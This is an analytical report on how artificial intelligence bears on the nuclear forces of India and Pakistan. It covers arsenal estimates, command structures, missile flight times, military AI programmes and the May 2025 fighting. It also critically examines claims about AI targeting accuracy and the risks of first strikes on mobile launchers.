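# South Asian expert views on artificial intelligence and the nuclear forces of India and Pakistan

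## How do India and Pakistan control their nuclear weapons, and how little time would they have?

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours that have fought several wars since British rule ended in 1947. *Nuclear trends in South Asia*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the world's arsenals, records that both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and remain outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. More recently, their armed forces have taken an interest in artificial intelligence (AI), software that can, for instance, learn from thousands of photographs to pick out a missile truck in a satellite image.

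Indian, Pakistani and foreign experts disagree about how AI would affect a crisis between the two countries. Much of their disagreement depends on how many weapons each side has, who may order their use, how quickly a unit could fire one, and how many minutes a missile would take to cross the border. The public evidence on military AI in both countries concerns conventional forces, and neither government has disclosed whether it uses AI in its nuclear command.

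### The arsenals

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal, so the available figures are outside estimates. In the latest, published in the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. They count the missiles and aircraft that each country appears to have fielded, and check the result against the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. The breakdown below is also theirs.

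| | India: launchers | India: warheads | Pakistan: launchers | Pakistan: warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Land-based missiles | 88 | 104 | 126 | 126 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 16 | 12 | none | none |
| Other warheads in storage | – | 26 | – | 8 |
| Total | 152 | 190 | 162 | 170 |

The "other" warheads are ones that India and Pakistan may have made for missiles still entering service. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, separately estimates that India has about 190 warheads. This is weaker confirmation of the SIPRI figure than it appears, because The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) quotes Hans Kristensen as the estimate's author, and he is also the first author of the SIPRI chapter.

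The totals are close, but the forces differ. India plans against China as well as Pakistan. Its three longest-range missiles, the Agni-III, IV and V, account for 48 of its warheads. They can fly more than 3,200 km, much farther than a war with Pakistan would require. Pakistan's force is all for use against India, and much of it is short-range. Of its 126 land-based launchers, 50 carry missiles with a range of 300 km or less. Pakistan has no nuclear missiles at sea yet.

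Both India and Pakistan have aircraft and several types of missile that are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Someone watching one take off cannot tell which it is carrying. Analysts call this entanglement, a term that also covers other ways conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors, missiles or networks, so that an attack on one may hit the other.

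### Who decides

In India, civilians decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The government announced a Nuclear Command Authority in January 2003. Only its Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, may authorise nuclear use. The national security adviser heads an Executive Council that advises the Political Council and carries out its directives. The Strategic Forces Command, a military headquarters, manages the weapons and would carry out an order to fire.

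Pakistan's formal arrangement looks similar, and it has changed a great deal in the past year. The prime minister also chairs its top body, the National Command Authority. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* describes the authority as the country's highest civilian-military decision-making body, with control over the development, deployment and use of strategic forces. The Strategic Plans Division, a largely military staff, serves as its secretariat and has long handled planning and the security of the arsenal.

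Below that level, the chain of command is new. In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Constitutional Amendment, which abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post Field Marshal Asim Munir holds while remaining army chief. The amendment also created a National Strategic Command, which brings the nuclear commands of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. On 24 July 2026, according to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026), Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Syed Aamer Raza as its first commander. Raza comes from the conventional army and, according to Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza*, has never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the Army Strategic Forces Command.

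Sources disagree about whether this took the decision away from civilians. Indian Defense News' *Pakistan’s National Strategic Command Places Nuclear Control Under Asim Munir* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster News18, claims that it did, and that the prime minister now only receives information. The Quint, Zee News and The Media Line report that the National Command Authority keeps the final say. Their account is better supported, because The Quint and Zee News also set out the legal rules for the new post, while Indian Defense News cites no provision that removes the prime minister's authority.

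But those same rules give the army firm control of everything below the prime minister. The commander must be a serving army general, and the prime minister appoints him on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces. DNA India's *पाकिस्तान के परमाणु हथियारों की कमान आई इस जनरल के हाथों में* (2026), a report in Hindi, says that the National Assembly has also passed a bill to amend the law on the National Command Authority, which the defence minister introduced on 20 August. The Quint had expected the amendments to make the Chief of Defence Forces the authority's deputy chairman. If they do, Munir will be second in the body that decides on nuclear use and will also recommend the officer who carries out its decisions.

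### How ready the weapons are

Storing warheads apart from missiles is probably a more reliable form of control than legal authority, because nobody can fire a weapon by mistake or in a panic while its parts are in different buildings. Kristensen and Korda judge that Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage, separate from their launchers.

Analysts long assumed the same of India, but they are now less sure. India has begun to keep some missiles in canisters, sealed tubes in which the warhead can stay attached permanently, and it has sent submarines on patrol. Because a submarine without warheads at sea would not deter an attack, Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may occasionally put about 12 warheads on a single nuclear-powered submarine, though they attach "considerable uncertainty" to that figure. Outsiders have little to check it against, since many operational details of India's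 strategic forces remain classified, according to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) relays interviews in which former senior officials reportedly said that India could release some of the weapons it intends for Pakistan within seconds or minutes, rather than the hours outsiders had assumed. This testimony is second-hand, the article does not name the officials, and SIPRI's 2026 estimate still counts only the Indian warheads on the submarine as deployed. But if the officials were right, India could fire part of its force before an incoming Pakistani missile arrived, which it could not do if it first had to fetch the warheads from storage.

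### What each side says about using them

India's declared policy is no first use. The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* summarises this as a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. That would also cover a nuclear attack on an Indian tank column that has crossed into Pakistan.

The pledge also has an exception. In 2003 India reserved the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, which, as the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) notes, amounts to allowing first use under certain conditions. In 2016 the then defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, suggested that India should not feel "bound" by the policy, but later said this was his own opinion. No government has withdrawn the pledge. Whether it would hold under pressure,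 and whether Pakistani planners can safely believe it, has long been disputed.

Pakistan makes no such promise. It faces a larger conventional army and wants nuclear weapons to deter an invasion as well as a nuclear attack. Its policy, called full-spectrum deterrence, is to hold nuclear options against threats at every level. The best example is the Nasr, a missile with a range of 70 km. Nayyar and Mian (2015), in *Pakistan and the Nasr Missile*, explain that Pakistan developed it to deliver nuclear warheads against advancing Indian armour. They argue that such weapons would be of limited use on the battlefield and could still turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

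Pakistan has never published a formal nuclear doctrine, so it is unclear what would lead it to use its weapons. The closest it has come is a list of four red lines that Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, gave in 2001. The BBC reports them as major territorial loss, destruction of key military assets, economic strangulation and political destabilisation. A year later President Pervez Musharraf gave a higher threshold, saying that Pakistan would use the weapons only if its very existence as a state were at stake. That is hard to reconcile with a missile meant to stop tanks near the border, unless one thinks a successful armoured advance would itself threaten the state.

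The vagueness is meant to make an Indian general stop early, because he does not know how much territory counts as "major", but it also means he could cross the line without noticing. In its 2003 statement of doctrine, India threatened "massive" retaliation for any nuclear first strike. If both governments did what they have said they would do, firing one Nasr at one armoured column would bring a large-scale nuclear attack on Pakistan. Many people doubt that India would carry out the threat over a single battlefield weapon, and Pakistan's reliance on the Nasr makes more sense if its planners share that doubt.

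### Flight times

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts like a thrown stone. Over short distances one can ignore the Earth's curvature, the air and the burn, and get a fair estimate from school physics. A stone thrown at 45 degrees, the angle that covers a given distance with the least energy, at speed v, travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It stays in the air for t = √2 × v/g. Put the first equation into the second and the speed drops out:

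t = √(2R/g)

This gives 247 seconds (about 4 minutes) for 300 km and 350 seconds (a little under 6 minutes) for 600 km. The time grows with the square root of the distance, so doubling the distance adds only about 40 per cent to the time.

The standard published treatment is by three physicists. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, used an approximation that comes to the same formula, and then added a minute for the burn and a minute for the descent through the atmosphere. These are their results for some hypothetical attacks:

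| Launch point and target | Distance | Coasting time | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha air base (Pakistan) to New Delhi | 581 km | 347 s | 8 min |
| Agra air base (India) to Lahore | 608 km | 354 s | 8 min |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 km | 484 s | 10 min |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 km | 553 s | 11 min |
| Air base near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 645 s | 13 min |

The approximation gets worse with distance. On the longest route the exact formula gives 701 seconds of coasting instead of 645, but between Sargodha and Delhi the error is only about 10 seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, gives similar figures of about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for India's short-range Pralay to reach Islamabad.

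An attacker could shorten this flight time by firing at a lower angle, on what engineers call a depressed trajectory. In a simulation by Mian and colleagues, a missile on such a path covered 611 km in 312 seconds and never rose above 54 km. At full range, the same missile flew 1,082 km in 556 seconds and climbed to 250 km. The flatter path requires a more powerful missile, because it needs a speed of about 3 km per second, compared with about 2.4 for the least-energy path over the same distance. Both countries have missiles with more than enough range, so five minutes is a reasonable estimate for the bad case at this distance. Targets closer to the border could have less time.

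Cruise missiles fly under power all the way, usually at low altitude. The fastest in the region is the BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. At about 0.9 km per second, it would cover 300 km in about five and a half minutes. It may take longer in practice. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, very likely a BrahMos and certainly unarmed, according to the Pakistani military. Pakistani officers said it crossed 124 km of their airspace in 3 minutes and 46 seconds. At that average speed, 0.55 km per second, 300 km would take about 9 minutes. This slower figure is uncertain because the same officers put the missile's speed at Mach 2.5 to 3, which does not fit their own distance and time, and India disputed their map of the flight. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, although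 Indian media often say it can.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Mian and colleagues put the distance from Sargodha to Delhi at only about 7 per cent of a typical US–Soviet range. If flight time scales with the square root of range, a missile would cover that distance in about eight minutes. The worst case that American planners feared in the Cold War, a submarine close to the coast firing on a depressed trajectory, would have given them about ten minutes, according to NTI's figures. New Delhi and Lahore would have less than that from an ordinary land-based missile on an ordinary path. Mian and colleagues concluded that warning would at best leave time to confirm that an attack was real, and none to deliberate.

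A prime minister can take longer than eight minutes to decide if the government expects enough of its weapons to survive the attack for it to retaliate later. India's no-first-use pledge assumes that India can do this. The time pressure is greatest for a government that fears it will lose its weapons, or its ability to give orders, when the missiles land.

### From warning to launch, and where AI could enter

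Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. When a radar or satellite detects an object, officers have to establish what it is (flocks of birds can produce strong radar returns), where it is going and whether others are following. They then brief the people with authority to act, who consult and decide. If the decision is to fire, the order goes out with codes that prove it genuine, and the crews check the codes and launch. NC3 also includes continuous routine work, such as tracking where each weapon is and whether it functions.

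The accident of March 2022 tested the early steps in this chain in peacetime. Pakistan detected the missile but had trouble with the next step, working out what had happened and why. Its air force reported first picking the missile up near the Indian town of Sirsa, while Indian officials later said it had come from near Ambala, about 175 km away. With no explanation from India, Pakistan suspended military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases on high alert. According to Pakistani officials, India did not use the military hotline, and it took two days to make a public statement.

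AI could do different jobs along the chain. In pattern recognition, software learns from labelled examples and then labels new data, for instance by marking a radar track as probably a missile rather than an aircraft. It does not propose a response. In decision support, software filters incoming data, ranks threats or lays out options, and a person chooses. In automation that acts, the system carries out a step without waiting for anyone to approve it.

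This last function does not require AI. A fixed rule that fires missiles whenever two radars raise the alarm would be fully automatic, and engineers could have built it decades ago. Mian and his colleagues wrote in 2003 that geography left so little warning time that any response within it would have to be "predetermined and automatic". They warned that if this response were launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands, a false alarm could well start a nuclear war.

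The line between support and automation is also less firm than the definitions suggest. An official who has ninety seconds to approve the option at the top of a screen makes the decision legally, but perhaps in no other sense. A News reported that Pakistan told the UN Security Council that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control. That wording rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it allows software that shapes what the human sees.

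Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems around the world. They say people generally assume that it mostly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it is not used for targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis. This assumption is about nuclear-armed states as a group and is not evidence about India or Pakistan in particular.

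### Crisis stability

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first or fears that it has to. Suppose that Pakistan's warheads are kept at a few storage sites and its commanders, fearing an Indian strike on them, order the warheads moved to their launchers. Indian satellites detect the convoys. Indian commanders cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so they consider hitting the launchers before they can fire. Neither government wanted a nuclear war, but each now has a reason to act quickly. If both had been confident of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, Pakistan might have left the warheads in storage.

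The likelihood of such a spiral depends on the kind of fighting. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, told the BBC after the clashes of May 2025 that the danger of nuclear use stays "relatively small and manageable" as long as there is no major ground combat along the border. In a ground war, he said, the prospect of enemy troops overrunning a side's positions creates pressure to use its weapons or lose them. The Nasr has a range of 70 km, so it would have to be near those positions to be useful.

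## What military AI do the two countries have, and what did the fighting of May 2025 show?

India publishes far more about its military AI than Pakistan does. It has the bigger budget, and its defence ministry answers questions in parliament and promotes home-made technology. The longer list of known Indian systems therefore only partly reflects a lead over Pakistan. Officials and journalists in both countries also use "AI" for almost any recent software, including a weather app.

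### India

The Indian programme began on 8 February 2019, when the Ministry of Defence set up two bodies through an order titled *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). The Defence AI Council gives general direction. The defence minister chairs it, the three service chiefs sit on it, and it is supposed to meet twice a year. The Defence AI Project Agency, under the civil servant in charge of defence production, sets technical standards, ranks projects and releases money as they reach milestones.

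The ministry promised the agency Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees, then about $14 million) a year for five years, and told each service to set aside the same amount from its own budget. The total is Rs 400 crore a year. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* still gives this as India's annual plan, but relies on documents from 2022 and 2024. It would be about 0.05 per cent of India's defence budget for 2026–27, which Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* puts at about Rs 785,000 crore. Real spending on AI is probably higher, since an air-defence network that contains some AI would normally be paid for from the air-defence budget, but the published figures show only what was planned.

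Much of the early work was in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of data from satellites, aircraft, drones, radars and intercepted signals. In January 2019 an Indian minister told parliament about a Rs 73.9 crore project to apply AI to intercepted signals, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019). By 2022 the air force had a unit writing software for planning air campaigns, according to a parliamentary reply from the Press Information Bureau (2022), the Indian government's publicity office. Another ministerial reply, in Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence roadmap for all defence PSUs put in place*, lists 70 AI projects at state-owned defence firms, 40 of them complete. A completed project could be anything from a prototype to a system in daily use, so the count doesn't show how many are in use.

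In air defence, the best-known system is Akashteer, which links the army's radars, other sensors and ground-based weapons in one network. The air force has its own Integrated Air Command and Control System, which merges live data from radars and aircraft into a single picture. It is unclear how much Akashteer does by itself. Financial Express calls it a "fully automated" control and reporting system, while South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, calls it "fully AI powered" and autonomous. A system could combine radar tracks and send them to missile crews without human help but still leave the crews to decide whether to fire. Neither publication offers evidence that Akashteer fires by itself.

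The smallest systems on the Indian list are rifle sights. The navy bought some from an Israeli company in 2020, and army units now use a later model that tracks a target with computer vision. The sights are military AI, but it is hard to see how they could affect a nuclear crisis.

On 21 October 2026, India told a UN committee that it had a domestic framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. Two days later, the defence minister released a new doctrine for land warfare. According to The Tribune's *Army officers to be trained in use of AI*, the doctrine includes training officers to use AI as a decision-making tool, and the army wants drone operation to become a secondary skill across its force of 1.2 million.

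The largest announcement, reported on 27 October, was an agreement between the armed forces and Sarvam, an Indian company that builds large AI models. Das, in *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force*, lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion (combining reports from different sensors into one picture) among the agreement's aims, with humans keeping oversight of operational decisions. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) had already reported talks in April about a Rs 300 crore defence AI centre involving Sarvam and other start-ups.

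Sarvam is still to build all this, and the forces may not have the computers to run it. Pawan Anand, a retired major general who follows military technology at a Delhi think tank, says in Mint's *‘Army has moved into AI’* that the army's connections are good and its training data "almost in place", but that it still lacks high-end computing power.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's air force set up its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. According to South Asian Voices, the centre works on automatic threat recognition, data fusion and "cognitive" electronic warfare, which usually means jamming that adapts to the signals it detects. It seems to do mostly local development and training.

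The most visible display of AI by Pakistan's air force is an exercise called Golden Eagle, completed in February 2026. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, describes networked units that used AI to help share data and combined cyber, space and electronic warfare. Crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Khan, an independent analyst who used to help run the Stimson Center's South Asia programme, adds that Pakistan's army is also investing in AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, cyber operations and drones, mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. The exercise is good evidence of what the air force wants to do, but poor evidence that the software works, because the organisers plan the events in advance.

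Much of Pakistan's equipment comes from China and Turkey. In September 2026 its air force displayed Chinese J-10 fighters, Wing Loong II armed drones and HQ-17AE air-defence missiles, and Turkish Akinci drones and a Turkish counter-drone system. This list comes from Hindustan Times' *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey*, which is plainly hostile to Pakistan, but the air force had posted the display itself. South Asian Voices also reports a June 2025 plan to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, and Chinese offers of a longer-range air-defence missile and an airborne radar aircraft.

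Neither publication documents what AI, if any, these aircraft and missiles carry. Some commentators count them all as military AI, but a drone that a pilot steers over a radio link does not need AI to fly or fire.

Pakistan's latest announcements give just as little detail. In September 2026 its army signed a memorandum with Powerus, an American maker of autonomous systems, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan turns to US Drone Powerhouse POWERUS in push for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Business Today notes that the company has not disclosed the size of the first order. On 1 November a military spokesman said the armed forces were incorporating AI to meet new threats, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan capable of intercepting any drones sent from Afghanistan, India* (2026). Later that month Pakistan and Turkey agreed to work more closely on unmanned systems and electronic warfare,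 according to the same newspaper's *Pakistan, Turkiye explore expanded defence cooperation in advanced military technologies* (2026).

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near the town of Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants it says Pakistan supports. Pakistan denied involvement.

India struck back early on 7 May in what it called Operation Sindoor. It said the targets were terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. According to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian air force jammed or bypassed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished the mission in 23 minutes.

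The two air forces fought that same night, mostly at long range. South Asian Voices puts the number of aircraft in the conflict at 125. Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian jets. India later admitted losses without giving a number and made its own claims about Pakistani aircraft. India also displayed pieces of Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles, which show that Pakistan fired them but not whether others hit their targets.

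Over the next two days both sides sent drones. According to Indian figures in Business Today, Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 locations, from Leh in the Himalayas to Sir Creek on the Arabian Sea. Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, says in BOL News' *Pakistan warns Taliban of 'heavy price' over threats and drone attacks* that India sent dozens of advanced drones and that Pakistan intercepted them. The claims of success come from each side's own government.

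On 10 May India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. Some of the missiles were types whose warheads an observer could not identify in flight. False images of the battle also spread online. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. US President Donald Trump announced it and claimed credit, but India says the two militaries settled it directly.

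### What AI is supposed to have done

None of these events is by itself evidence of AI. South Asian Voices claims that cities and military installations were attacked with "AI targeting", but does not identify any such strike. Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, claims in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026) that rapid detection sped up alerts in "at least one phase" of the crisis. She does not say which phase or whose alerts, and she accepts that political control stayed intact.

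The only detailed account comes from the Indian army. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had been in charge of the army's information systems during the operation, briefed reporters in New Delhi on 6 October 2025. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports him saying that the army had used around 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI tools combined data from many sensors, assessed threats and summarised the events of the previous three hours. They also produced heat maps, which helped a joint control centre decide where to send resources.

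Nearly all of this is decision support. Sahni said that the army kept a "human in the loop" throughout, meaning that people remained part of each decision. He also said that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. Both can be true, but how reassuring they are depends on how long people had to examine each target, and press reports of his briefing don't include those times.

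His list also included the weather app, which the army built with the national meteorological department to forecast wind deep inside Pakistani territory, so that artillery could aim better at long range. It may well have been the most useful tool on the list, but it played no part in finding targets.

### The 94 per cent claim

Sahni's briefing is also the source of the 94 per cent accuracy figure that now appears in many articles about AI and nuclear risk. He said the army had used 26 years of records of Pakistani radio and radar emissions, which included the past movements of each piece of equipment. Transmitters differ in frequency and signal pattern, so an analyst can often tell what type of equipment is transmitting, and sometimes which unit owns it. During the fighting, the army combined these records with live data from drones, radars and satellites, and a model estimated where a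 given gun or missile unit would be. "With this modelling and live feed, 94 per cent accuracy was achieved," Sahni said, in the version of his remarks in The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*.

The number already varied between reports of the same briefing, and it changed again in an article that Afzal wrote for Asia Times some months later:

| Report | Accuracy | Of what | Years of past data |
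|---|---|---|---|
| The Tribune | 94%, also given as "more than 94" | Locating guns and missile units near the border | 26 |
| ThePrint | 94% | The same | 26 |
| Rediff | "over 90" | Tracking sensors and the units they belong to | About 26 |
| Asia Times | About 94% | Identifying targets | 20 |

So the 94 per cent claim is about locating equipment. It is not a hit rate, although the phrase "accuracy in targeting" makes it sound like one. When Afzal warns that a small share of targets "may still be misidentified", she reads the figure roughly as meaning that six of every 100 targets were the wrong kind of object. Her worry is fair, but the figure does not measure how often that happened.

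Even as a measure of location, the 94 per cent figure means almost nothing without more information, because Sahni's words fit two very different results. Suppose Pakistan has 200 units near the border. If the model gives positions for 50 of them and gets 47 right, it is 94 per cent accurate, but the army has found fewer than a quarter of the units. If it gives positions for all 200 and gets 188 right, it is also 94 per cent accurate, and that would be a remarkable achievement.

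A lot also depends on how much the units move. If 90 per cent of them stay put from one week to the next, reusing last week's list would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the model would add four percentage points. A location could also count as right if it is within 50 metres, which is accurate enough for artillery, or within five kilometres, which is not.

An outsider cannot check any of this from the reports of the briefing, which omit how many predictions the army scored, how close counted as correct, and how the army found out where the units really were. The figure also comes from an interested party, because Sahni had headed the army directorate that developed the application and was speaking at a briefing about the success of Indian technology.

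It is plausible that 26 years of signal records helped the Indian army find Pakistani units that were transmitting, and General Sahni was in a position to know. But his number deserves almost no weight, and it certainly can't be used to estimate how many nuclear launchers India could find, because he was talking about guns and missile units "on the border".

It is also unclear whether the system played any part in the attacks on air bases, the most dangerous of the conflict. Air bases do not move, and their coordinates have been known for decades. The Tribune reports that the navy and air force can use the army's data, but not that the air force used it to choose its targets on 7 or 10 May.

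India's claims for Akashteer are hard to judge for a different reason. South Asian Voices reports that India credited the system with stopping incoming drones. But Business Today's list of the weapons used includes ordinary anti-aircraft guns and Pechora and OSA-AK missiles, which are Soviet designs that long predate modern AI. When a gun crew shot down a drone, Akashteer may have given them better warning, or they may have seen the drone anyway. Without a comparison of crews with and without Akashteer, there is no way to tell how much the software helped.

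### Pakistan's account

Pakistan has offered no comparable figure, and its spokesman has declined to describe how its forces use AI. In the interview that BOL News carried, Reuters asked Chaudhry whether the military used AI to pick out targets in Afghanistan. He replied that he could not "go into specifics", but added that "we are using all sorts of technologies". This confirms that Pakistan uses AI somewhere in its armed forces, but it does not establish a role for AI in May 2025, since the question was about Afghanistan.

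Even if the Indian drones were intercepted, as he claims, that does not show whether AI helped. India's claims for Akashteer have the same weakness.

How much China helped Pakistan is also disputed. Sahni spoke of "overt and covert support from China" during the fighting, and in India's parliament the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi raised the integration of Chinese and Pakistani forces. South Asian Voices looked at the Pakistani air force's AI centre and found some research exchanges with China, but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. This is some evidence against the strongest Indian suspicions, although China could have passed on satellite data through many other channels.

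Some commentary is also generous to Pakistan. Afzal writes in Asia Times that Pakistan's decision-making stayed controlled because officials chose to defend their territory without broadening the conflict. She offers no evidence of what those officials were thinking, and Pakistan did strike Indian bases on the last day. Her account of Pakistani restraint has less support than Sahni's account of Indian precision.

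### AI inside nuclear command

Everything so far concerns conventional forces. Khan judged in March 2026 that, in nuclear command (NC3), AI "is not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia". She is probably right. Both countries reserve the decision to launch for a very small group of people, and Khan notes that neither has signalled support for letting machines make it. But she presents her claim as an expert's assessment and cites no document or official to support it.

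Her sentence also covers only launch. It would still be true if Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division used AI to sort satellite images, or if India's Strategic Forces Command used it to predict when a missile part will fail. One would expect to find AI first in support work of this kind.

In October 2026, the member of parliament Manish Tewari spoke for India at the UN. He said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. He did not say whether India uses AI for warning or to advise its leaders.

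Public sources reveal much more about budgets, contracts, exercises and official promises than about software. A program that ranks radar tracks does not appear in satellite photographs the way missiles, air bases and plutonium plants do. Only disclosure or inspection could establish that a country's NC3 contains no AI, and neither government offers either.

The conventional programmes might overlap with the nuclear forces in a few places, though this is not evidence that the nuclear forces use AI. The Sarvam agreement extends to joint organisations under the headquarters that signed it. India's Strategic Forces Command draws on all three services, but the reported terms do not make clear whether it could use Sarvam's tools. In Pakistan, the air force runs the AI centre and also flies the aircraft that SIPRI counts as nuclear launchers.

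AI is more likely to reach nuclear decisions through shared sensors. A radar network that tracks drones may also pick up a ballistic missile, and officers responsible for nuclear warning would have good reason to want its data. If they get it, AI that the army bought to shoot down drones would affect what a prime minister hears in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody decided to put AI into nuclear command. South Asian Voices says that satellites already serve both battlefield surveillance and strategic deterrence, but does not name one.

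## Could AI-enabled surveillance expose nuclear forces to a first strike?

AI in the conventional forces could affect a nuclear crisis even if it is never used in nuclear command. India's army says its software located Pakistani guns and missile units in May 2025. A Pakistani commander who hears this has to consider whether similar software could locate his nuclear launchers. Khan argues that AI could affect a crisis just by changing what leaders believe about survivability, the chance that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to strike back.

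Counterforce means attacking the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command, not its cities. Most of the debate is about India doing this to Pakistan, which has no nuclear missiles at sea to use if its forces on land were destroyed.

### The argument, step by step

Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear-policy researcher at an air-power think tank in New Delhi, gives a full recent version of the argument in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026). Sethi starts with the faint traces that a missile launcher, which is a large truck, may leave in several kinds of data, such as a long shape in a satellite picture, a moving dot on a drone's radar or a short radio transmission. An analyst who sees only one of these traces could easily miss the launcher. AI can search far more of this data than people can, and can link the traces to one vehicle.

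If AI-enabled surveillance works, launchers that rely on movement for protection become easier to find. Sethi writes that a military with AI "could be more capable" of finding them, while Khan states without qualification that AI-enhanced surveillance offers better tracking of mobile weapons. Neither gives an example of AI finding a nuclear launcher.

The country that owns the launchers then starts to fear losing them. Sethi thinks it might keep its weapons on high alert in peacetime or look for ways to confuse the sensors. Khan adds that it might feel pressure to act first in a crisis. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a conference report from the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, also warns that AI in warning and targeting systems could create "use it or lose it" pressure. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, thinks the concern already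 shapes policy. Akhtar's *Stability under Pressure* (2026) describes Pakistan's modernisation as less about a bigger arsenal than about survivability, and names AI-enabled surveillance among the reasons.

Pakistan could move launchers out of their garrisons to make them harder to hit, but India might mistake this for preparation to attack. It could also raise the alert level, for example by mounting warheads in advance, which would increase the risk of accidents. Or it could fire early, either before any attack or on warning of one.

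Firing early is the step that would start a nuclear war, and it has the weakest argument behind it. A Pakistani leader who fires first to avoid losing his weapons replaces the risk of an Indian attack with near-certain Indian retaliation. That makes sense only if he is almost sure India will attack anyway.

### Finding a launcher that moves

Outsiders don't know how well India can track Pakistani launchers, but some arithmetic shows how hard the job is. If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and India loses sight of it for t hours, it could be anywhere within r = 40t kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of πr². Doubling the time quadruples the area. The last column below assumes that one nuclear warhead wrecks any truck within 2 km. All these numbers are illustrative.

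| Time unseen | Radius | Area to search | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 1 |
| 8 minutes | 5.3 km | 89 km² | at least 8 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | at least 100 |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 45,000 km² | at least 3,600 |

AI can shorten only some of these gaps. If a drone films a launcher but an analyst takes half an hour to reach that part of the video, the launcher could already be 20 km away. Software that flags it within a minute makes the search area 900 times smaller. But if the next satellite doesn't pass for three hours, the software has no new images to analyze until then, and the launcher could be anywhere in an area slightly larger than Switzerland.

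A ballistic missile takes roughly eight minutes to fly 600 km. So even if India could see a Pakistani truck-mounted launcher when India fired, the launcher could drive 5 km before the warhead landed. An armed drone overhead would avoid this problem, if it could survive over Pakistan.

Heavy launchers mostly keep to roads, so in this respect the job is easier than the table suggests. If only three roads lead away from the last sighting, after half an hour's driving the launcher must be somewhere on at most 60 km of road, and 15 warheads would be enough instead of 100.

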